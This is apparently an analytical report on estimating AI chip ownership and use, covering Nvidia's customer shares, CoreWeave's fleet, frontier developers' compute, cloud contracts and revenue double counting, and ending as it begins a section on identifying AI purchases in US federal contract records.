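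*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The other $47.5 billion came from Nvidia's ACIE category, which grew 195% in a year, compared with 71% for Hyperscale. As Libnanews points out, ACIE's growth cannot all be attributed to specialised AI clouds, because Nvidia groups them with industrial firms and enterprises.

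Under the August definition, the hyperscalers' share fell by 13 points that year. With the October 2025 figure from the May slides, the fall would appear to be only three points. Fortune (2026) reported that Kress told investors in August that customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data-centre business. They had made up half in the quarter to April before Nvidia reclassified the company as a hyperscaler, and 43% afterwards.

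### Analysts' estimates for each company

Neither category separates Microsoft from Google, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide the hyperscalers' purchases. Bloomberg's analysts published the shares of Nvidia's total revenue that came from individual companies. Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle.

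To compare Omdia's chip counts with Bloomberg's revenue shares, Epoch AI first converts the counts to revenue shares. It assumes that the five companies together provided 45% of Nvidia's revenue and divides that 45% in proportion to their chips. Microsoft has 485,000 of the 1,199,000 chips, so its share is 18%. Epoch then converts shares of total revenue to shares of data-centre revenue. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so a company that provided 7% of total revenue provided about 8% of data-centre revenue.

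| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, scaled to 45% of total revenue | Epoch AI, share of data-centre revenue in 2024 | Epoch AI, share of data-centre revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | not given | 4.7% | about 5% | 7% to 8% |

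The Bloomberg and Omdia estimates agree closely only on the companies' relative sizes. Epoch AI chose the 45% figure partly to be consistent with Bloomberg, so the match can't be used to check the five companies' total. Omdia's count of all Nvidia's chip sales in 2024 was also well below Epoch's, although it may have covered only part of the year.

Meta is a rare case where the estimates can be compared with a company's own statement. In January 2024 it said it planned to buy about 340,000 Hopper chips that year, 50% more than Omdia later estimated. That would be 12.5% of the 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold. But Meta never confirmed carrying out the plan, and it may have bought fewer Hoppers and more Blackwells.

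The analysts' figures stop around the beginning of 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI therefore had to choose shares for 2025 to fit Nvidia's statements about its customers. Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data-centre revenue to the large cloud providers for most of the year. In the 2024 estimates, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had only 37%, and Oracle presumably had less than 8%. Some of these companies' shares must have risen, so Epoch raised Oracle's and added a little to Amazon's and Google's.

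Some evidence suggests that Amazon and Google kept buying Nvidia chips while they expanded production of their own. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. An order of $10 billion would be about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025. The buyers cancelled or delayed some of these orders because of overheating, but they presumably bought other Nvidia products too. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for either Amazon or Google. It also considers a share of 15% unlikely, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

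### The check against capital expenditure

Microsoft and Meta buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so their capital expenditure limits how much they can have spent there. The check that Epoch AI uses is a ratio:

share of capital expenditure spent with Nvidia = company's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue × that revenue ÷ company's capital expenditure

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $193.7 billion in the year to January 2026. If Microsoft provided 21% of it, Microsoft spent $41 billion, or 37% of its capital expenditure of about $110 billion in 2025. An 11% share for Meta would be $21 billion, or 30% of its $72 billion capital expenditure. Epoch estimated that Nvidia purchases were already about 30% of Meta's capital expenditure in 2024, and on its data an 11% share would mean that this ratio fell in 2025, while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch found a fall implausible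 and raised Meta's share to about 13%, which brings the ratio to 35%.

This check can rule out a very large error, but not one of a few percentage points. Epoch AI also tried to estimate the two companies' Nvidia purchases directly from their capital expenditure, and got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The difference between 18% and 21% for Microsoft is worth nearly $6 billion a year. Meta's ratio also doesn't have to rise every year, since the company could have spent more on buildings in 2025 for chips that would arrive later. Capital expenditure cannot independently confirm the 13%, because Epoch used it to choose that figure.

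The method works less well for Google and Amazon. Google's capital expenditure of about $90 billion in 2025 was $18 billion more than Meta's, but Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs and several times that on TPU data centres as a whole, so it could easily have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did. Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler, but a large minority of the money goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

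Analysts have written less about Oracle's purchases, so estimates of them rely more on capital expenditure. Oracle's capital expenditure in the four quarters to November 2025 was about $35 billion, half of Meta's. Judged by that alone, Oracle would account for about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI raised this estimate to between 7% and 8% because Oracle leases its data centres and says that the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure goes on equipment. Two companies with the same capital expenditure can therefore buy very different numbers of chips if only one of them owns its buildings.

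Oracle's largest site gives another way to test the estimate. A share of 7% to 8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, its data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had about half that number. That proportion is plausible because OpenAI was Oracle's largest cloud customer but not its only one. The estimate fits less well with a Financial Times report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for Abilene, or $100,000 a chip. Epoch AI puts the usual cost of a GB200 rack, including networking, at less than $50,000 per chip, and suspects that the $40 billion covered more chips or other equipment.

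### From revenue shares to chips

Large buyers tend to pay less, so a hyperscaler's share of the chips is slightly larger than its share of the revenue. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do. Epoch AI treats the neoclouds' price as the price for all other customers. If that price is P, the hyperscalers' discount is d and their share of the market is h, then

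average price = h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price, P(1 − d), shows how many more chips they get for the same money:

correction = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

For h = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the correction is 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or 1.056. If other customers pay $40,000 a chip and hyperscalers pay $36,000, the average price is $38,000. At that average, $38 million buys 1,000 chips, but a hyperscaler would get 1,056 for the same money. With a 5% discount, the correction is 1.026.

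Strictly, h must be the hyperscalers' share of chips, because the average weights each chip equally, but Nvidia discloses shares of revenue. For a revenue share r, the exact correction is 1 ÷ (1 − (1 − r)d), or 1.053 for the same numbers. The difference is far too small to matter here. Even at a 10% discount, hyperscalers that account for 50% of the revenue would have bought only about 53% of the chips.

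The last step is to multiply the corrected revenue share by the number of chips sold. Epoch AI estimated that 541,000 B300s were sold from July to September 2025. A revenue share of 21% and a correction of 1.056 would give Microsoft about 120,000 of them, or 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI assumes here that each hyperscaler buys the same mix of Nvidia chips as other customers outside China, and that its share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue equals its share of revenue from those chips. The second assumption is less accurate when Nvidia was selling its slower H20 chips to China. If H20s made up a tenth of data-centre revenue and hyperscalers bought none, hyperscalers that accounted for 50% of the total would account for about 56% of the rest.

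Epoch AI does not account for the time chips spend with server builders, so its figures for a single quarter may credit hyperscalers with chips they have not yet received. The ownership totals exclude chips that Nvidia has made but not delivered. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

### CoreWeave's fleet

For CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, Epoch AI does not need Nvidia's revenue shares. CoreWeave is a public company whose business is almost entirely AI compute, and it has disclosed both the number of its GPUs and the power capacity of its data centres. At the end of 2023 it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW). A year later it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW. It had therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW:

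290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 chips = 1,472 watts per chip

Nearly all of the new chips were H100s or H200s, which use up to 700 watts each. The rest of the power is for other server parts and the equipment around the servers. Epoch AI compared the result with the specified power of an H100 server, which is 1,275 watts per chip, or 1,454 watts after adding 14% for other computing equipment. The close match supports Epoch's assumption that CoreWeave reports only the power for computing equipment. If its figures included cooling, the watts per chip should have been noticeably higher.

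During 2025 CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity each quarter but not its GPU count. Capacity grew from 360 MW to 850 MW. Since CoreWeave was now installing Blackwells, Epoch AI estimated 2,080 watts for each B200 and 2,258 for each B300. It assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and took about three months to install them early in the year and about five weeks by the end. From this, it estimated that CoreWeave added roughly 247,000 GPUs, for a total of 497,000 in operation, or 781,000 H100-equivalents.

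The 90% interval for that total is 758,000 to 805,000, which looks too narrow for an estimate that depends on an assumed mix of chips. The 490 MW that CoreWeave added could power about 333,000 H100s, or 217,000 B300s with as much computing power as 549,000 H100s. If older chips were a larger share of CoreWeave's purchases than of other customers', its fleet would have more GPUs and less compute than Epoch estimates.

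Two other calculations suggest that the total is about right. If a Hopper rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell for $3, and customers use 80% of the capacity, the fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The rents and the rate of use are guesses, however, and at 70% use the estimate falls to $4.3 billion. The second calculation uses the ratio of compute to power at Abilene, 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, 850 MW would support 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6% less than Epoch's estimate.

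CoreWeave also owned chips that it had not yet installed. Epoch AI assumes that by the end of 2025 the company had bought the chips for about 40% of the power capacity it would add in the next quarter, and estimates its whole stock at 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100-equivalents. The calculation appears to contain an error. Epoch gives the number of uninstalled chips as 79,000, but adding those to the 497,000 installed chips makes 576,000. The 79,000 seems to cover all of the 145 to 200 MW that Epoch expected CoreWeave to add that quarter. Forty per cent of that capacity would power 26,000 to 36,000 Blackwells, which would bring the total much closer to 520,000.

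CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. But its 852,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 4% of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates xAI's compute separately, based on xAI's data centres, and groups most smaller owners together without naming them.

### AMD's chips and custom chips

There is much less evidence about AMD's customers. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of all MI300X chips, AMD's main AI product that year, while Microsoft bought 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats Meta's and Microsoft's shares as high estimates because two customers seldom buy 80% of a product. For 2025 it uses the same shares with wide ranges, such as 30% to 60% for Meta. It assigns no MI300A chips to the hyperscalers because these were mainly for scientific computing at places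 such as US national laboratories. Any error has a limited effect because AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

Custom chips can be assigned to owners without estimating each customer's share. Epoch AI assigns every TPU produced through the end of 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon.

### The results

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Because these are shares of cumulative purchases, the rise to 71% means the five companies must have bought more than 71% of the compute sold in between.

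Some of the increase comes from Epoch's own adjustments. The shares it chose for the five companies add up to about 53% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and nearly 60% in 2025. It based the change on Nvidia's statements and on capital expenditure, but no analyst's estimate for 2025 confirms it. The total for the five is less sensitive to such errors than the figure for any one of them. Nvidia's chips make up roughly two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so an error of five points in the group's share of those chips would change its share of all AI compute by about three points, and an error in the split between Microsoft and Meta would not change it.

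Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these are TPUs (90% interval 3.1 million to 4.5 million). Even at the low end of that interval, Google would probably be ahead of Microsoft, whose share of Nvidia's chips comes to less than 3 million H100-equivalents. A ranking by purchases from Nvidia would put Microsoft first and Google well behind.

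Google's lead depends on measuring compute in H100-equivalents, a unit Epoch AI considers most accurate for training. TPUs could compare differently with Nvidia's chips for running models.

Epoch's pages from spring 2026 give different shares for the hyperscalers. The launch post says "over 70%", while others say "over 60%" or "two-thirds". The figures may cover different chips or companies. The five hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia compute alone, according to Epoch AI, and their share of all AI compute is higher because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Leaving out Oracle, which has perhaps 4% of the world total, would lower the share from 71% to about 67%, or two-thirds. Two-thirds could also be the share at some date between early 2024 and the end of 2025. These explanations are inferences from the numbers, and "over 60%" may just be a cautious way to describe 71%.

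From 2026, researchers can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke in March of supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPU compute during the year. Epoch AI calculates that, at about 1,700 watts per chip, this is roughly 600,000 TPUs, equal in computing power to 1.4 million H100s. Epoch expects Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Assigning them all to Google would overstate Google's holdings and miss one of the few frontier developers that buy their own chips.

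## From owners to users: cloud contracts and model access

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, so they barely appear in ownership data. For example, Epoch AI credits the chips at Oracle's Abilene data centre to Oracle. But OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on Oracle's September 2026 earnings call. As of 2026, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

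For AI labs inside large companies, ownership data instead overstate compute, because the labs share their parent companies' chips. Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with outside cloud customers and Google's other products. Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shares Meta's chips with recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI notes that Meta trains some of these models on thousands of GPUs. Counting all of a parent company's chips as its lab's would overstate the lab's compute by a factor of two or three.

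### Estimating each developer's compute

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users dataset estimates the compute available to five developers for research, training and inference. It counts rented chips even when they are idle. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only the largest US developers and omits the leading Chinese ones.

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to chip counts as it did for CoreWeave, by dividing the power by the watts each chip needs.

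An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network. A GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would be 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matches the mix Nvidia sold, after allowing for the installation delay. This is plausible because OpenAI reportedly rents on long contracts, so it keeps its old chips and adds current ones. Epoch's median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

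OpenAI did not specify what it meant by power capacity. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the figures cover only computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other building loads, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's cloud bills provide a separate check. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI converts spending like this:

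H100-equivalents = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100-equivalent per hour × 8,760 hours)

The spending estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million, only 6% below the power estimate. For the end of 2024, however, the spending estimate is 506,000 and the power estimate is 384,000. Epoch prefers the power estimate because a spending total covers a whole year, and converting it to a December rate requires assuming how fast spending grew.

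Epoch AI has to make that assumption for Anthropic in 2024 because it has no power figure for that year. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. At Epoch's estimated price of $1.95 an hour, $2.5 billion pays for an average of 146,000 H100-equivalents over the year. Anthropic was growing quickly, so it must have had more than that by December. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was then spending at an annual rate of $3.6 billion, enough for 209,000 H100-equivalents.

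The main evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Because OpenAI had an interest in how it compared with Anthropic, Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI also assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of the power. Trainium2 provides less computing power per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips, but raising its share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's total computing power by only 15%.

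The memo does not fit well with Anthropic's reported spending. In 2025 Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity but spent only 42% as much on cloud compute. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it used many Trainium chips and TPUs. The two figures may also use different accounting. Amazon's sites at New Carlisle and in Mississippi provide some support for the memo. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 there at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million H100-equivalents is plausible.

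### Dividing Google's and Meta's chips

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI starts with the parent company's chips, subtracts those not yet installed, and estimates the lab's share of the rest. The table gives the median at each step. These medians come from a simulation, so multiplying them doesn't exactly reproduce the final estimate.

| Step | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
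|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents the parent owned | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| Share in operation | 69% | 74% |
| H100-equivalents in operation | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
| Lab's share of those (90% interval) | 46% (32% to 67%) | 52% (33% to 81%) |
| Compute rented from other companies | none included | 0.09 million |
| Lab's compute | 1.58 million | 1.00 million |

Google's chief financial officer said about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes some DeepMind compute, because Google Cloud sells DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46% of Google's machine-learning compute.

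Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI thinks Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic does, and Anthropic probably used under 1 million H100-equivalents for all its inference, so business use of Gemini should require fewer than that. For the other percentage, Epoch looks at the "Alphabet-level activities" expense reported by Google's parent company, Alphabet. This was $16.8 billion in 2025, mostly for AI research and development, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development. But the expense also includes philanthropy and legal costs, and much of the AI spending goes to staff. SemiAnalysis attributes about 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own figure of 50% for Cloud, because the two together would leave only about 10% for consumer products and everything else.

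The evidence on Meta is no better, and Epoch AI calls its own range "vibe-sy". Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, which includes recommender systems but also things unrelated to AI. Analysts guessed on a podcast that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributed roughly half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to Meta's AI lab.

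SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest of the five to estimate. Most of its chips were at two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which SpaceX, now its owner, has described in stock-market filings. Epoch AI puts the two sites at 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented compute. The filings also put an upper limit on how much compute SpaceXAI could have rented, because its spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, and part of that was for equipment it owned.

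### The results and the rankings they support

These are the estimates for December 2025 that Epoch AI published when it launched the dataset.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
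| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Company filings and data-centre analysis |

Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The documented model includes a one-in-three chance that part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running, which may explain the difference.

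OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over DeepMind, but the two intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed. Epoch AI is much more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, even though their intervals overlap too. This is partly because the two estimates share some possible errors. If Nvidia's servers use more power than Epoch assumes, for example, both companies have less compute than it estimates, and OpenAI is still ahead. OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025 and spent more than twice as much on cloud compute.

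SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Its interval lies entirely below Anthropic's and overlaps only with Meta's. Meta's lab was probably not the leader, although Meta as a company owned more compute than OpenAI rented. The intervals don't determine the order of DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's lab.

Who uses compute can change without anyone buying a chip. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX still owns the chips, but Anthropic now uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the deal left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Even Google, the largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October.

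### Less than half of the world's compute

The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably in operation at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 with more tentative figures. It put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% of operating compute, and the labs at Google and Meta at roughly 15%.

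If chips take two quarters to begin operating instead of one, only about 12 million were in operation, and the five companies' 6.1 million would be 51% of them. But a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer chips running. At the low end of Epoch's range for each company's share in operation, the total for the five falls to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million.

These figures exclude the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own compute, or about 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Including them would raise the share to 41% with a one-quarter delay and to about half with a two-quarter delay. The finding is therefore fairly secure for the usual delay but would be borderline if installation were slow.

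Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. The essay suggests it goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), recommender systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, whose compute is unknown.

### Private purchases in public accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic are private, but most of their suppliers are listed companies that must report large contracts and large customers.

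Contracted backlog is the earliest sign of a big purchase. Microsoft's was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. The next month, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion at the end of December. The $233 billion increase only approximately matches OpenAI's commitment, because other customers were also signing contracts and Microsoft was delivering on old ones. The backlog had reached $677 billion by the end of September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. It includes many kinds of commercial products, such as office software, so it doesn't measure compute alone.

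Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion in September, more than eight times its yearly revenue at the current rate. The company expects about half of it to become revenue within 36 months, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. That would be about $110 billion a year, compared with the roughly $30 billion a year that Oracle's cloud infrastructure business currently earns. Much of the backlog must therefore be for compute that Oracle has yet to install. 龙 reports that revenue from the latest contracts, worth more than $30 billion, will not arrive before Oracle's 2028 financial year. Counting backlog as compute in use would credit Oracle's customers with chips they may not get for years.

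Customer concentration notes reflect current use more closely than signed contracts do. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had $2 billion of revenue, and two unnamed customers provided 45% and 20% of it. Epoch AI identifies them as Microsoft and OpenAI. The larger customer had provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, which fits Microsoft's long-standing position as its dominant customer. If Epoch is right, OpenAI paid CoreWeave about $400 million in the quarter, an annual rate of $1.6 billion. OpenAI had signed contracts with CoreWeave worth $22 billion in 2025, but most of that compute had not yet been delivered.

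According to the same note, no other customer provided more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, so Meta was paying at most $800 million a year. Meta's contract with CoreWeave, worth $14.2 billion through 2031, averages about $2.3 billion a year, so at most about a third of the contract was active.

Purchase commitments appear in the buyer's accounts, which helps only when the buyer is publicly traded. At the end of 2025, Meta reported non-cancellable commitments of about $30 billion for 2026, while its publicly reported cloud deals come to only $7 billion to $8 billion a year. The $30 billion also covers other purchases, so it is an upper limit on what Meta had agreed to pay for rented compute that year.

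Microsoft has gone further and disclosed its revenue from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the company's quarterly filing that this revenue was $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. For the financial year to June 2026 it was $24.1 billion, according to Infobae. These figures are the most direct public evidence of a private developer's payments to a cloud company, but they also include the share of its own revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, reportedly 20%. Microsoft has not said how much of the $10 billion comes from that share. If OpenAI earned a hypothetical $15 billion in the quarter, $3 billion of the $10 billion would be revenue share and $7 billion would be cloud spending.

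### What a cloud bill buys

Even if Microsoft published the exact cloud bill, researchers would need a price to convert it to chips, and prices vary widely. SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey implies $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent on a long contract. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for its 110,000 GPUs. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100s, and Google is paying about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. A bill of $7 billion a quarter would pay for about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at $1.30 an hour, but about 710,000 at $4.50.

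Rents also change over time. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in early 2026. According to 龙, Oracle chief executive Clay Magouyrk said on an earnings call that customers had renewed or taken over every GPU contract that expired that quarter at prices 20% higher, even though most of the chips were at least four years old. A customer renewing one of these contracts would spend a fifth more for the same compute.

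### Counting the same dollar twice

One payment can appear in several companies' accounts. In this invented example, OpenAI signs a contract to pay Oracle $1.00 for compute over five years. Oracle buys a server for $0.60 from a server builder, which has paid Nvidia $0.45 for the chips in it.

| Record | When it appears | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's backlog | At signing | $1.00 |
| Nvidia's revenue | Before the chips start work | $0.45 |
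| Server builder's revenue | Before the chips start work | $0.60 |
| Oracle's capital expenditure | Before the chips start work | $0.60 |
| Oracle's revenue | Over five years | $1.00 |
| OpenAI's costs | Over five years | $1.00 |

Adding all six lines gives $4.65, although OpenAI pays only $1.00. Even adding just Oracle's revenue, Oracle's capital expenditure and Nvidia's revenue gives $2.05. The right figure for counting chips is Nvidia's $0.45, and for measuring what a user spends it is OpenAI's $1.00.

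If Microsoft rents a server from CoreWeave and then rents it to OpenAI, both cloud companies report revenue from it, which adds another entry for the same machine to the revenue data. The effect could be large for CoreWeave if Microsoft really provides 45% of its revenue.

Prepayments make the overlap harder to see. Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.5 billion in the quarter it reported in September, and CNA reports that customers' prepayments covered $11.4 billion of it. Adding those prepayments to Oracle's capital expenditure would count the $11.4 billion twice. Some of Oracle's newest customers supply their own hardware instead. Oracle's backlog then includes contracts to run chips it does not buy, so a researcher who inferred chip purchases from the backlog would assign those chips to the wrong owner.

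### Revenue from model access

Researchers sometimes use a developer's revenue from model access as evidence of how much compute it has. This evidence is weak because much of a developer's compute earns nothing directly. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025. It also serves around a billion people, and those who don't pay use compute without adding to its sales.

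An AI company's revenue and compute can grow at very different rates. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Assuming a fixed amount of compute per dollar of revenue would imply that Anthropic's compute more than tripled in three months.

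Sales through cloud companies distort revenue comparisons between developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI account for them differently. On a $100 sale, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, while OpenAI reported $20 before 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has received nothing from sales through Microsoft's cloud since it renegotiated with Microsoft in April 2026. All three cases could involve the same amount of computing.

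Anthropic paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from selling its models. Epoch AI estimates that this was 20% to 40% of what customers spent, which implies sales through the clouds of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, out of Anthropic's total revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch uses a figure of roughly $1 billion and estimates that these sales took about 10% of Anthropic's compute. They may have been a larger part of the business by early 2026. OpenAI claimed that under OpenAI's accounting rules, Anthropic's revenue rate would have been $22 billion instead of $30 billion.

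Panels of business spending track purchases by AI customers. The Ramp AI Index, for example, uses payment data from customers of Ramp, a US corporate card and bill payment company, to estimate the share of those businesses that pay for AI products. The sample leaves out consumers, governments and any business that doesn't use Ramp, so it is not representative of all AI customers. An adoption rate also counts a firm with five subscriptions the same as a firm with five thousand. A business that buys Anthropic's models through Amazon may appear in the payment data only as a customer of Amazon. Such a panel can show that one developer is gaining on another in business customers, but it provides very little information about how many chips either of them uses.

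Falling prices also make it harder to infer compute use from revenue. Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a word or part of a word. If the price falls by four-fifths, a customer who spent $1,000 on 100 million tokens can spend the same amount on 500 million. The developer's revenue from this customer would be unchanged, but the compute it uses to serve them could be five times as high, or the same as before if a more efficient model needs only a fifth of the computation per token. The price cut might reflect more efficient models, cheaper chips or a lower profit margin, and revenue alone isn't enough to determine which.

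Gross margins are mostly private. Epoch AI considers margins of 40% to 80% for Anthropic's sales through clouds. If the rest of the revenue pays for compute, $1 billion of yearly sales corresponds to between $200 million and $600 million of compute. At $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, $200 million pays for about 5,000 H100-equivalents for a year, while at $1.30, $600 million pays for about 53,000. The same sales figure could therefore correspond to amounts of compute that differ by a factor of about ten, not counting compute used for research or free users.

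Developers know how they divide their compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track this split and that governments set up confidential ways for them to report it, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public.

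## How AI purchases are picked out of government contract records

US government contracts are usually listed in a public database, unlike private companies' purchases, but it is hard to tell which are for AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, from Stanford University, puts federal contract spending at $682 billion in fiscal 2020, of which analysts had identified only about 0.25% as AI spending.

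### What a contract record contains

Agencies report their contracts to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), and the USAspending website offers contract records for download. The table shows the most useful fields, filled in for an invented contract.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Agency | Department of Defense |
| Vendor | Example Analytics, Inc. |
| Description | AI TOOL FOR AIRCRAFT MAINT SCHEDULING |
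| Industry code | 54: professional, scientific and technical services |
| Product or service code | A code for IT services |
| Obligated value | $2 million |
| Potential value | $15 million |

The industry code comes from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which federal agencies use to classify businesses. Analysts often use only its first two digits, such as 54 for professional services, 51 for information (which includes software and data hosting), and 33 for the part of manufacturing that includes computers. The product or service code describes what the agency is buying. A contract with several parts normally gets one industry code and one product or service code, both based on its largest part. If $1.5 million of the invented contract's first $2 million pays for engineers and $500,000 pays for rented GPUs, both codes describe the engineers' work.

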